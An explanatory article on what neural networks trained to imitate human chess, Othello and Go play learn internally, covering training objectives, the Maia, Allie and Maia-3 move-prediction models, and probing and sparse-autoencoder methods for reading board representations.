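# What models trained to imitate human game play learn inside

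## What is imitation training, and how can anyone see what a network has learned?

In board games, imitation training means training a neural network to predict the move a player made in a recorded game. The network receives a position, or the list of moves that led to it, and outputs a probability for every possible next move. Training raises the probability of the move the player chose. Researchers have built such networks for chess, Othello and Go (a game of surrounding territory with stones), and some training sets contain millions of games from online game sites.

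The network is never given the rules of the game. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained their Othello network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of squares, one square per move. The lists don't show the board, which other moves would have been legal, or which squares are neighbours. The network still came to pick legal moves most of the time. It might have stored a very long list of correlations between moves, or it might work out the state of the board internally and derive the moves from that. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that a training objective of this kind reveals little about how a network meets it. Experimenters can check whether the network computes the board, though whether doing so amounts to "understanding" the game is a separate dispute.

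### The games and their notation

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A new disc must trap a straight line of opposing discs, in any direction, between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then flip to that colour. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) splits legality into three conditions: the square is empty, the disc flanks at least one opposing disc, and it is that player's turn. Turns don't always alternate, because a player with no flanking move has to pass. A game lasts at most 60 moves, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. Flipping makes the board hard to track for a network that receives only the squares played, because a disc can change colour many times and the list of moves never records the change.

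Chess uses a board of the same size, with columns lettered a to h and rows numbered 1 to 8. Pawns step forward and capture diagonally, knights (N) jump in an L shape, bishops (B) slide along diagonals, rooks (R) slide along rows and columns, and the queen (Q) does both. The king (K) moves one square at a time, and a player wins by attacking the enemy king so that it cannot escape. In standard notation, which gives pawns no letter, 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 means that White moved a pawn to e4, Black replied with a pawn to e5, and White then moved a knight to f3. The notation usually gives only the destination, so a reader can tell where the knight came from only by knowing where the knights stood.

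Chess players also have ratings, such as Elo, that estimate their strength from past results. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the available points. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual range as roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest humans, though exact numbers vary between rating systems.

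These games are useful for studying networks because researchers can check the results against known answers. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues observe that a chess transcript determines the position exactly, whereas ordinary prose does not determine the events it describes so precisely. They also explain that making a legal move requires working out whose turn it is, where every piece stands, which pieces can move, and where the chosen piece may go. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, adds that a researcher can list all the legal moves in a position and use a strong chess engine (a program built to win) to evaluate each one. Researchers can therefore compare a network's internal activity with the true board, its output with the rules, and its preferences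 with the best move available.

### The training objective

The quantity that training reduces is the cross-entropy loss. For one position it is

loss = −ln p(move played)

where p is the probability the network gave to the move in the record. Suppose the network gives 0.50 to one move, 0.30 to another, and spreads the remaining 0.20 over everything else. The player chose the move with 0.30, so the loss is −ln 0.30, or about 1.20. Had the network given that move 0.60, the loss would have been 0.51. The training procedure computes how each of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) affected the loss, shifts them all slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over the whole collection of games. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), which describes chess networks that imitate individual grandmasters, uses the same formula summed over positions but counts only the moves of the grandmaster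 in question, since the opponents' moves would blur the style.

The loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match how often people choose each move, including mistakes. The formula doesn't account for whether a move helps to win, or even whether it is legal. Suppose that in some position 70% of players choose the sound move and 30% make the same blunder. A network that predicts 0.70 and 0.30 has an average loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. A network that predicts 0.99 for the sound move and 0.01 for the blunder would play better chess, but its average loss is 1.39.

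Two measures of success follow from this. Move-matching accuracy is the share of positions in which the network's top-ranked move is the one the person played, so the example with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30 would count as a miss. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) also reports perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A network that always gave the human move a probability of 0.25 would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if it picked at random among four moves. Unlike move-matching accuracy, perplexity improves when the network gives the human move a higher probability, even if it still ranks another move first.

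### Where the games come from

The same objective can produce quite different networks, depending on who or what played the games. A person's move reflects the rules, the position, some strategy, habits, and the player's strength, and all of these can help a network predict it. Li and colleagues collected about 140,000 human Othello games from two online sources of championship play.

The researchers also had a computer generate 20 million training games by playing legal moves at random. Random games contain no strategy, so the only thing to learn from them is which moves are legal. If the player picks evenly among ten legal moves, the best possible prediction gives each a probability of 0.10, and the average loss can't fall below ln 10, or about 2.30. Random play is therefore a clean test of whether a network can learn the rules, but a network trained this way doesn't imitate people, and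 findings about it may not carry over to networks trained on human games.

Self-play training does away with the recorded games. AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, introduced, started from random play with only the rules supplied and improved by playing against itself. Its network outputs move probabilities p and a forecast v of the result. Before each move, a search procedure plays out many possible continuations, with the network as its guide, and returns its own move probabilities π. After the game, the network's weights θ change so as to reduce

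(z − v)² − Σ π ln p + c‖θ‖²

in which z is the actual result (−1, 0 or +1), the sum runs over the possible moves, and the last term keeps the weights small. The middle term is a cross-entropy, just as in imitation. What differs is the target, which here comes from a search for winning moves and in imitation comes from a person. Later systems vary the details: *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), for instance, replaces the squared error with a second cross-entropy over win, draw and loss.

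Monroe and colleagues trained the same network design on human games and on self-play games. They trained Maia-3, which predicts human moves, on human blitz games from the site Lichess. They trained the other version, a component of a very strong engine, on stored self-play games from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. Comparing such networks can help show where their concepts come from, because a concept found in a self-play network cannot have been copied from human games.

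### Inside a transformer

Most of these networks are transformers, the design that large language models also use. A transformer takes its input as a series of units called tokens. In Othello-GPT, each token is a move, and the vocabulary has 60 entries, one for each square where a player can place a disc. In Chess-GPT, the network in Karvonen (2024), *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, each token is one character of a game transcript. In Maia-3, the tokens are the 64 squares, each with a code for the piece on it.

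This choice affects how to interpret every result about such a network. Maia-3 receives the board as input, so finding the board in its internal activity would be unsurprising, and the interesting questions are about what else it computes. Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT receive only moves, so if the board appears in their internal activity, they have computed it from the moves.

For each token, the network maintains a running vector called the residual stream, which is 512 numbers long in both Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT. The network is a stack of layers (eight in Othello-GPT), each of which reads from the residual stream and adds its result back in. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from one token's vector to another's. In a network that reads moves in order, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. A small feed-forward network, the MLP, then processes each token's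 vector separately. After the last layer, the policy head turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for each possible move. Networks such as Chess-GPT instead score each possible next character and produce a move over several steps. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations, which researchers examine.

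### Probes and their baselines

Some evidence of what a network has learned comes from its outputs alone. Toshniwal and colleagues write each chess move as a starting square followed by a destination, so Nf3 becomes g1f3. They give a network the opening moves of a game and then only the first half of the next move, such as f1, where White has a bishop. If the network's top prediction is a square the bishop can reach, that is consistent with the network tracking the board. If it predicts g2 while a White pawn is there, the move is illegal. But even many correct predictions don't show how the network arrived at them.

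A probe looks for the board directly. It is a small classifier, separate from the network, that takes activations as input and outputs a fact about the position. To build one, a researcher runs the network on thousands of games, saves its activations, and labels each saved vector with the true answer, which an ordinary program obtains by replaying the moves. The network's weights stay fixed and only the probe learns. In its linear form the probe is

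P = softmax(W x)

where x is the activation vector, W is a table of learned weights with one set for each possible answer, and P gives the probability of each answer. For chess, Karvonen trained a separate probe for each square at each layer, with 13 possible answers: empty, or one of the six pieces in either colour. The training set was 10,000 games that the network had never processed, and the test set was another 10,000.

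A toy version has two activations instead of 512. Let x = (2, −1), and suppose the probe for one Othello square has learned the weights (1, 1) for "empty", (1, −1) for "black" and (−1, 0) for "white". Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives scores of 1, 3 and −2. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 12%, 88% and under 1%, so the probe predicts "black".

Researchers often prefer linear probes because they can compute so little themselves. The contents of a given square are not a simple weighted sum of the moves so far, so a linear probe that reads them accurately must rely on computation the network has already done. A more powerful probe might do part of that computation itself, or memorise its training examples. The review *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a check for this by Hewitt and Liang. They scrambled the labels so that a probe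 could succeed only by memorising, and compared its score on the scrambled task with its score on the real one. Nonlinear probes tended to do well on both.

Even a linear probe's score means little without a baseline. On a chessboard, answering "empty" for every square is right for at least half of them, because there are never more than 32 pieces on the 64 squares. A stricter baseline is the same probe's score on an untrained network with the same design and random weights. Karvonen's best probe on an untrained 16-layer network classified 74.7% of squares correctly, because a network with random weights still preserves a lot of information about the moves it was given. A trained network's score is evidence of learning only if it is higher than that.

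Training can improve a network while barely changing a probe's score. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) describes probes on a network that designs molecules. The probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy, although only the trained one could produce useful molecules.

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect this. It shows that a linear probe can recover almost any reasonably smooth quantity from a random network that is wide enough. In the paper's simulation, which had two hidden coordinates, an untrained network about 100 units wide was enough. The paper suggests also predicting the network's activity from the coordinates, to see how much of that activity they explain. At a width of 1,024, the coordinates explained about 99% of the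 activity in a network trained with a penalty on large weights and about 20% in an untrained one, while the ordinary probe scored nearly perfectly on both. The problem looks less severe for chessboards, where a probe on the untrained network still gets a quarter of the squares wrong, so training can still produce a visible improvement. It is still a good reason to distrust any probe result reported without a comparison to an untrained network.

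A failed probe is also weak evidence. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes the consensus that it shows only that the property is not linearly readable where the researcher looked.

### From information to use

If a probe beats its baseline by a wide margin, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it when it picks a move. Belinkov cites language-model experiments with differing results on whether networks use what probes can read. Ravichander and colleagues found that a probe could read a property from a network even when the property was useless for the network's task. Elazar and colleagues erased properties that probes had read accurately, and the language model's performance did not necessarily fall by much. But when Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust how a model represented whether a verb's subject was singular or plural, the model did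 better on sentences that tested this. Researchers therefore have to find out by experiment, in each case, whether the network uses the information.

In this experiment, called an intervention, the researcher leaves the input alone, changes the activations partway through the computation, and checks whether the network's moves change as they should. Karvonen adds or subtracts a multiple of a probe's weight vector. In the toy example, subtracting 1.5 times the "black" weights from x gives (0.5, 0.5), which changes the probe's output to "empty". The arithmetic guarantees that change, so the test is whether the network's output also shifts toward moves that would be legal with the disc gone. Li and colleagues used nonlinear probes, which provide no single vector to subtract, so they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output matched the board they wanted. Ablation, a cruder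 intervention, removes a component's contribution altogether. Litman ablates Maia-3's attention heads one at a time and records how the score of a given move changes.

Probes have one more limitation, which is that someone must decide in advance what to look for. Sparse autoencoders avoid this, as *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) explains, because they need no labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum

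x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

where each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, each f is the strength of that feature in the current position, and b is a constant. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt vector and the total strength of the features, so that only a few are active at once. The hope is that each feature will then stand for one recognisable thing.

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 autoencoders on a chess network and as many on Othello-GPT. One chess feature was active when the player to move had a knight on f3. Another responded to any rook attacking a queen, anywhere on the board. Many others tracked only surface details, such as a particular character in the transcript. Because the true board is known, the team could also score the autoencoders. For each fact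 on a prepared list, they found the feature that best predicted it, then averaged those features' scores over the list. A feature that corresponds to something real but unlisted does not raise the score.

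## How are models trained to predict human moves, and how well do they do it?

Researchers trained networks to predict human moves in Go before chess. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) used convolutional networks, which slide small grids of learned weights across the board so that a pattern produces the same response wherever it appears. The network took in a stack of 19×19 grids marking each side's stones and any point where the rule against repeating a position forbade a move, and it gave a probability for each point on the board. Its top choice matched the expert's move in 41.1% of positions in one collection of games and 44.4% in another. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) reported 55% accuracy on professional games with a 12-layer network, about as accurate as a strong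 human player (6 dan).

Clark and Storkey left the previous moves out of the input because they worried that the network would learn shortcuts, such as playing near the last move, instead of learning to read the position. They also pointed out that the best move doesn't depend on how the position arose, and that a network trained on experts' moves might do badly when given weaker ones. The designers of the later chess networks disagreed about this choice, which affects accuracy.

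### Maia

By 2020, developers usually made chess programs play at a human level by weakening a strong engine. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) tested whether weakened engines choose the same moves as weaker people. They set different limits on how far ahead Stockfish, a leading engine, could search, and compared its moves with those of Lichess players rated from 1100 to 1900. Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of the human moves. Every version matched strong players better than weak ones, and the versions that searched deepest were generally the best predictors even of weak players. Versions of Leela Chess Zero from different stages of its training matched at most 46% of the human moves, and each version's accuracy was about the same at every rating.

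McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's Maia uses Leela's convolutional design but is trained on human games. It consists of nine networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, each trained on 12 million games between players in its band. The networks predicted 46% to 53% of human moves, and each was most accurate for players at or near the rating it was trained on. But the 1100 and 1900 networks chose the same move in 65% of positions.

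Maia processes the position once, without searching ahead, and outputs the move with the highest probability. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a small search of ten simulated continuations, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. A likely reason is that search favours moves that hold up a few turns later, while players at these ratings often choose moves because they look natural.

Maia also took the previous 12 plies (a ply is one move by one player) as input, which added about 3 points. Later comparisons list Maia as a model without move history, which doesn't fit the original description.

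### Putting the rating into the network

Because the nine networks are separate, nothing keeps their predictions consistent. The networks for 1300 and 1500 might predict a good move in some position while the one for 1400 predicts a blunder. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) counted the positions in which the probability of the correct move rose with each step up in rating. It did so in about 1% of positions for the original Maia networks and 27% for Maia-2, a single network that takes the players' ratings as input.

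Giving a network a rating so that it imitates players of that strength is called skill conditioning. Maia-2 has a learned vector for each 100-point band, plus one for everyone below the lowest band and one for everyone above 2000. Convolutional layers first turn the board into a set of 8×8 maps, and each map then becomes a token in a transformer. In the attention step, every token produces a query vector and a key vector, and the dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how much information passes between them. Maia-2 changes the queries:

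q′ = q + W(e_player, e_opponent)

where the two e vectors stand for the ratings of the player to move and the opponent, and W is a table of learned weights. The same position can therefore lead the network to combine its maps differently at 1100 and at 1900. In tests, changing the mover's rating altered up to 22% of the predicted moves, and changing the opponent's rating altered up to 6%.

Tang and colleagues gave each rating band its own vector because they didn't expect play to change in proportion to rating. They also dropped the history because they called its effects "anecdotally small" and because a network without it could be used on puzzles and other isolated positions.

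### Allie

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a language model with 355 million parameters that treats a chess game as text. Its vocabulary has one token for each of the 1,968 possible pairs of starting and destination squares, including promotions. Zhang and colleagues started from GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on ordinary text, and trained it further on 91 million Lichess blitz games, in which each player has a few minutes. Allie's input is the time limit and the two players' ratings, followed by all the moves so far.

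Allie learns one vector for a rating of 500 and another for 3000, and blends them according to where the player's rating falls between the two. If every rating had its own token, there would be too few games for each one, and the network would have to learn that 1500 is closer to 1505 than to 2000.

Besides the next move, Allie predicts the game's result and how long the person will think. Its predicted thinking times correlate with the real ones at 0.70. When Allie uses its optional search to look ahead, it runs c × t simulations, where t is the predicted thinking time and c is a constant that Zhang and colleagues set so that the average is 50 simulations. A position with twice the average predicted thinking time therefore gets about 100.

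Skill conditioning alone did not make Allie play at the requested strength against strong opponents. Zhang and colleagues tested several versions in 7,483 blitz games against people on Lichess. Without search, and with the rating input set to match the opponent, Allie performed at about 1134 against players rated 1100, but only at about 2136 against players rated 2500. With the search described above, it performed at 2528 against the 2500-rated players.

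### Maia-3

Maia-3 predicts human moves using Chessformer, a design that Monroe and colleagues also used for a chess engine. It comes in three sizes, with 5, 23 and 79 million parameters, and was trained on Lichess blitz games played between January 2023 and July 2025.

Maia-3 treats each of the 64 squares as a token. For each square, 12 numbers record the kind of piece on it, out of six, and which side it belongs to. All 12 are zero if the square is empty. Maia-3 receives these numbers for the current position and the seven before it, which makes 96 numbers per square. Two rating vectors of 128 numbers each, one per player, bring the total to 352 per square. The program flips the board when Black is to move, so the input always shows the board from the mover's side.

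**The rating formula.** Like Allie, Maia-3 blends two learned vectors, but it places them at 0 and 5000. For a player rated k, the vector is

e = γ · e_weak + (1 − γ) · e_strong, with γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

For a player rated 1500, γ is 3500 / 5000, or 0.7, so the network receives 0.7 times the weak vector plus 0.3 times the strong one. At 1600, the weights are 0.68 and 0.32. No human player is rated 0 or 5000, so training adjusts the weak and strong vectors only through blends of the two. The blend changes linearly with rating, but later layers can respond to it nonlinearly, so the predicted moves need not change at a steady rate.

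**Geometric attention bias.** A transformer needs some record of where its tokens sit in relation to each other. Language models usually rely on distance along a line, which suits sentences but not chessboards. If the squares are laid out in a line, a1 and h8 are at opposite ends, yet a bishop can travel between them in one move. Maia-3 adds a learned bias to the usual attention score:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + B(i, j)

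Here q and k are the query and key vectors for squares i and j, d is their dimension, and B is the bias for that pair of squares. To calculate B, each layer compresses the vectors of all 64 squares into a summary of 128 numbers. It uses the summary to blend 128 stored templates, each a 64×64 table with an entry for every pair of squares. The blend is different for each attention head and changes with the board position.

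In one example from Monroe and colleagues, the query square is c1, which holds a white rook. The q · k part of the score picks out important pieces all over the board, and the bias picks out squares a rook's move away. Their sum picks out a black knight on c5 that is pinned, meaning it can't move without exposing a more valuable piece. At the 5-million-parameter size, replacing this bias with simpler encodings of position lowered accuracy from 55.4% to about 54.7%.

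**The from-to policy head.** Maia-3 scores chess moves as pairs of squares, since the starting square and destination identify almost every move. The policy head computes one vector for each square as a starting point and another for each square as a destination. A move's score is the scaled dot product of its starting vector and its destination vector, which gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 scores. For example, Nf3 at the start of a game is scored using the starting vector for g1 and the destination vector for f3. Additional scores cover the choice of piece when a pawn promotes.

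**Resampling.** Most Lichess games are between players near the middle of the rating range, so a random sample would mostly train the network to predict those players' moves. Monroe and colleagues sorted games by the two players' average rating into 22 bins: one below 600, twenty covering 100 points each from 600 to 2600, and one above 2600. They then drew the same number of games from each bin, as far as the supply allowed.

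Maia-3 has little to learn from at the highest ratings, because all players above 2600 share a single bin. When Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, varied only the rating input, the probability of the top move in one middlegame position fell from 0.65 to 0.27 as the rating rose to 3200. Nothing in the training data could justify such a large drop.

### Accuracy on a shared test set

Zhang and colleagues built a test set that later work has reused. It contains 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games played in 2022, with ratings spread roughly evenly. It leaves out the opening moves, which a network can memorise, and moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock, which tend to be erratic. Monroe and colleagues report these results on it, each with a margin of about 0.1 points:

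| Model | Input | Parameters | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-3, largest | board and 7 past positions | 79 million | 57.1% |
| Maia-3, middle | board and 7 past positions | 23 million | 56.6% |
| Allie with search | moves | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Allie | moves | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Maia-3, smallest | board and 7 past positions | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Maia-2 | board | 23 million | 52.0% |
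| Maia, network nearest in rating | board | 92 million in nine networks | 51.6% |

Zhang and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI, with the text of each game. It scored 53.7%, higher than Maia-2.

A blitz test may understate Maia-2's accuracy, because Tang and colleagues trained it on rapid games, which are slower. When Carlson compared the models on rapid games instead, which fall outside Maia-3's training data, Maia-3 was still more accurate at every rating. The largest Maia-3 matched 52.1% of moves by players rated 900 to 1200, compared with 48.7% for Maia-2. For players rated 2500 to 2800, it matched 61.2%, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2. The gap is probably wider at the top partly because Maia-2 uses one vector for everyone rated above 2000.

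Strong chess engines match many human moves without being trained to imitate humans. In the original Maia tests, Stockfish matched up to 41% of moves and Leela up to 46%, largely because many positions have an obvious best move. Imitation training therefore adds only around 10 points over a strong engine, so a gain of one or two points is larger than it looks.

### Why no model gets near 100%

People in the same position play different moves. Suppose that in some position, half of players rated 1500 choose one move, 30% another and 20% a third. A network that predicted these shares exactly would still match only half of the moves, because it has to pick one move. The highest possible accuracy is the share of the most popular move, averaged over all positions. Identifying the player to the network would raise this maximum, but not to 100%, since, as Tang and colleagues note, even one person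 doesn't always play the same move in the same position.

Nobody has measured the highest accuracy a model could reach. Monroe and colleagues suspect that models are already close to it for weak and intermediate players, where accuracy seems to level off at around 50% and a larger network helps little. Strong players are more consistent, but the reasons for their moves are harder to learn. Larger networks helped several times as much for strong players, and Maia-3's lead over Allie without search grew to as much as 5 points.

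This also explains why search can help with some players and not others. On the shared test set, search raised Allie's accuracy only for players rated 2300 and above. Carlson's system, Matilda, uses an engine to evaluate the 16 moves that Maia-3 ranks as most likely, and a small network trained for the task adjusts their probabilities using the evaluations. This raised accuracy from 61.1% to 68.2% for players rated above 3000, but improved the average loss by less than 1% for those between 2500 and 2800. A version trained on the same games without the engine's evaluations gained only about 0.5% at the high ratings, so the improvement came from the search, not the extra training.

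Another problem at the top ratings is that many of the "players" are programs. Carlson found that 76% to 98% of the raw data above 3000 came from engine accounts and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules, many of them for cheating. Carlson removed these accounts before training and testing. A model trained on unfiltered games at that level would largely imitate engines.

Carlson found the same pattern in Go. KataGo, an open-source Go engine, has a companion network that predicts human moves given the player's rank and era. Adding search results to that network's predictions made almost no difference for strong amateurs, but reduced the loss by about 2% for professionals. The gain was about as large for games from 2014 and 2015 as for games from 2025, so professionals memorising moves from modern engines can't fully explain it.

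### What the history adds

Monroe and colleagues trained the smallest Maia-3 with different amounts of history. It matched 54.0% of human moves with the current position alone and 55.4% with seven past positions. Using 31 past positions brought no further improvement. Tang and colleagues were therefore wrong to treat the effect of history as negligible, although it explains less than half of the accuracy gap between this network and Maia-2.

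The best move hardly depends on earlier moves. A few rules do, such as those on castling (a special joint move of the king and a rook) and repeated positions, and Maia-3's input has no separate markers for whether the king may still castle or whether a position has occurred before. That may account for some of the gain. But the gain shrank steadily as players' ratings rose, which suggests that most of it comes from what earlier moves show about the player. Recent moves can reveal a plan, or show that the player has just overlooked something. Clark and Storkey wanted to keep this kind of cue away from their network, because it helps to predict the player without requiring any knowledge of the game.

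### Models of individual players

A model can also learn to predict one person's moves. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) took the Maia network for players rated 1900 and trained it further on the games of a single player, doing this separately for 400 players. The extra training helped only when there were enough games. For players with 1,000 games, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 49.7%, probably because the network memorised the few examples it had. With 5,000 games it rose from 53.2% to 55.0%, and with 40,000 from 52.8% to 58.0%.

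These personal models could also be used to identify players. When the models were tested on 100 games by an unknown member of the group, the one that predicted the moves best belonged to the right player 98% of the time. Accuracy fell to 55% when only moves after the thirtieth ply were used, so much of it came from the openings. When only mistakes were used, defined as moves that cut the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points, accuracy was 98.9%.

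Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played the 5,000 games previously needed to imitate an individual. *Learning to Imitate with Less* reduces that number to about 20 with a system called Maia4All. The system starts from Maia-2 and replaces its rating-band vectors with one vector for each of many "prototype" players, who have long records and come from all levels. Training on their games makes the network more responsive to differences between individuals. For a new player, a second network finds the prototypes who play most similarly and averages their vectors. The system then adjusts only this averaged vector to fit the new player's games.

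With 20 games, Maia4All matched 53.2% of a new player's moves, compared with 51.5% for Maia-2. With 500 games it reached only 53.7%, so most of the improvement came from the first 20 games. Fitting a vector directly in Maia-2, without the prototypes, gave 51.9%. Maia4All needs less data than the older method, but the older method still gives larger gains for players with tens of thousands of games.

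Allie gives two players with the same rating the same blended rating vector, even if their styles differ. This is one reason Maia4All builds on Maia-2.

Famous players have proved harder to imitate. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) fitted a Maia-2 vector to each of 16 twentieth-century champions, but average accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 45.5%. Adding search cut it to 26.3%. By a different measure, search brought the overall distribution of a model's moves closer to the champion's. Sogliuzzo and colleagues conclude that move-matching accuracy misses part of a player's style, but warn that search and the compression behind their measure may simply smooth out differences. The size of the drop in accuracy is another reason for caution, since Allie's search left its accuracy almost unchanged.

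### Networks that receive the board and networks that receive the moves

Maia and Maia-2 receive the board, as Maia-3 does. Allie belongs with Chess-GPT and Othello-GPT, which receive a list of moves instead.

After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3, Maia-3's input includes a knight on f3. Allie receives only the tokens e2e4, e7e5 and g1f3, none of which names a piece. To represent the knight on f3, Allie has to combine the last token with the fact that a knight starts on g1. That fact isn't in its input, so Allie could only have learned it from the moves in other games. Later in the game, what is on a square may depend on a long chain of moves, and the token for a capture doesn't show which piece was taken, or even that one was. Yet in the human test games, Allie's top choice was legal in almost every position.

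If a probe of Allie identified the piece on f3 correctly 99% of the time, this would show that the network had reconstructed the position. A probe of Maia-3 with the same accuracy should do nearly as well on an untrained copy, because even random weights would pass the piece codes along. If a probe can't identify the piece in one of Maia-3's later layers, the network has discarded or re-encoded information from its input, whereas Allie may never have computed that information.

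The difference matters less for facts that neither kind of input includes directly. Both Maia-3 and Allie would have to compute whether a knight attacks two pieces at once, so a probe or feature for it is informative in either model. But both models receive ratings as input, so reading a rating from their activations shows little. Reading one from a network that receives only moves would mean that the network had estimated the player's strength from the play.

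Monroe and colleagues argue that a move-based network wastefully rebuilds the whole board at every token, while a square-based one can divide the position among its tokens. They suggest this partly explains why their 5-million-parameter model nearly matches Allie, which has 355 million. The two models also differ in training data and several other respects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

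What a network learns also depends on what it is trained to output. Maia, Maia-2, Maia-3 and Allie all learn to predict the result of the game alongside the next move, so any sign that they encode who is winning may come from that second task. Maia-2 also learns to output the legal moves in each position and details of the human's move, such as which piece moved and whether it gave check. These extra outputs raised its accuracy by about 0.7 points in a test on a smaller training set. Maia-2 therefore doesn't learn the rules from imitation alone, unlike Othello-GPT when it is trained only on human games.

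## Can a model that sees only the moves work out the board?

Toshniwal and colleagues tested this for chess in 2021 using only their networks' predictions. They trained 12-layer transformers on 15,000, 50,000 or 200,000 well-played human games. They prompted each network with part of a new game and the starting square of the next move, and counted how often its top prediction was a legal destination.

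The 1,000 test positions came from 51 to 100 moves into a game, well past the openings that a network could memorise. The networks' top prediction was legal in 74.0% of these positions with the smallest training set, 92.9% with the middle-sized one and 97.7% with the largest.

Some of this success may come from learning which moves people tend to play, because the prompt named a piece that a person had chosen to move. When the prompt named another piece that could legally move, the best network's accuracy fell to 91.9%. The network was also better at predicting one legal destination than all of them. For a piece with five legal destinations, for example, Toshniwal and colleagues counted how many of the network's top five predictions were legal. The network scored 85.6% on this measure, even for the pieces that people had moved.

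Another test measured more directly whether the network tracked where the pieces were. During training, the researchers added a letter for the type of piece to a random 15% of moves with the largest training set and 25% with the two smaller ones. At test time, they gave the network a game without letters, followed by a piece letter such as N, and checked whether it answered with the square of a knight that could move. With 200,000 training games, the answer was right every time for the type of piece that moved next in the game, and 99.6% of the time for other types. With 15,000 games, the figures were 91.3% and 89.3%. However, this version did not learn from the moves alone, because the letters gave it some information about the pieces.

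The networks also did worse when they were limited to the last 50 tokens, or about 25 moves. The share of legal predictions fell from 92.9% to 86.0% with the middle training set, and from 97.7% to 95.8% with the largest. A network that reconstructs the position should do worse without the earlier moves, because a piece may have been on its square since long before the last 25.

### Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the board in the model's activations. They trained two networks of the same design, one on human championship games and one on random games. Setting aside a fifth of the human games for testing left about 112,000 for training, compared with 20 million random games. Most of the well-known findings about Othello-GPT concern the network trained on random games.

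| | Trained on human games | Trained on random games | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top move is illegal | 5.17% | 0.01% | 93.29% |
| Squares misread by the best linear probe | 23.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Squares misread by the best nonlinear probe | 9.4% | 1.7% | 25.4% |

To check whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another on 20 million random games, none of which began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games from its training. This second network still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time, even though the test included games that began with C5. It can't have copied its moves in those games from the training set.

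The nonlinear probes were small networks with one hidden layer. Their own computation doesn't explain their success, since they did hardly better than the linear probes on the untrained network. Training had therefore added information about the board to the activations of both networks, but much less to those of the network trained on human games. The probe misread about six squares per board on average in that network, and about one in the network trained on random games.

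### Mine and yours

The linear probes did poorly because Li and colleagues had trained them to classify each square as black, white or empty. Li and colleagues concluded from the poor results that the network's encoding of the board was essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the network trained on random games and labelled the squares from the point of view of the player to move, as "mine", "yours" or "empty". Their linear probes classified at most 75.0% of squares correctly with the colour labels and 99.6% with the new ones, slightly more than the 98.7% for nonlinear probes with colour labels.

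The change of labels matters because a linear probe can add activations together but can't multiply them. Suppose the network stores two numbers about an occupied square:

- m is +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move, and −1 if it belongs to the opponent.
- t is +1 if Black is to move, and −1 if White is.

The disc is black when m and t have the same sign and white when they differ, so its colour depends on the product m × t. A linear probe has to decide between black and white using a weighted sum

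s = am + bt + c

which should be positive for black and negative for white. The two black cases require a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, and adding these gives c > 0. The two white cases require a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0, and adding these gives c < 0. No choice of weights satisfies both. A nonlinear probe can get round this by combining m and t in its hidden layer, while a linear probe for "mine" and "yours" only has to read m.

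This also explains why the linear colour probes scored about 75%. Whether a square is occupied is easy to read, since it depends only on whether anyone has played there. About half the squares are occupied on average over a game, so a probe that identified every empty square but did no better than chance on the colour of the discs would be right about 75% of the time.

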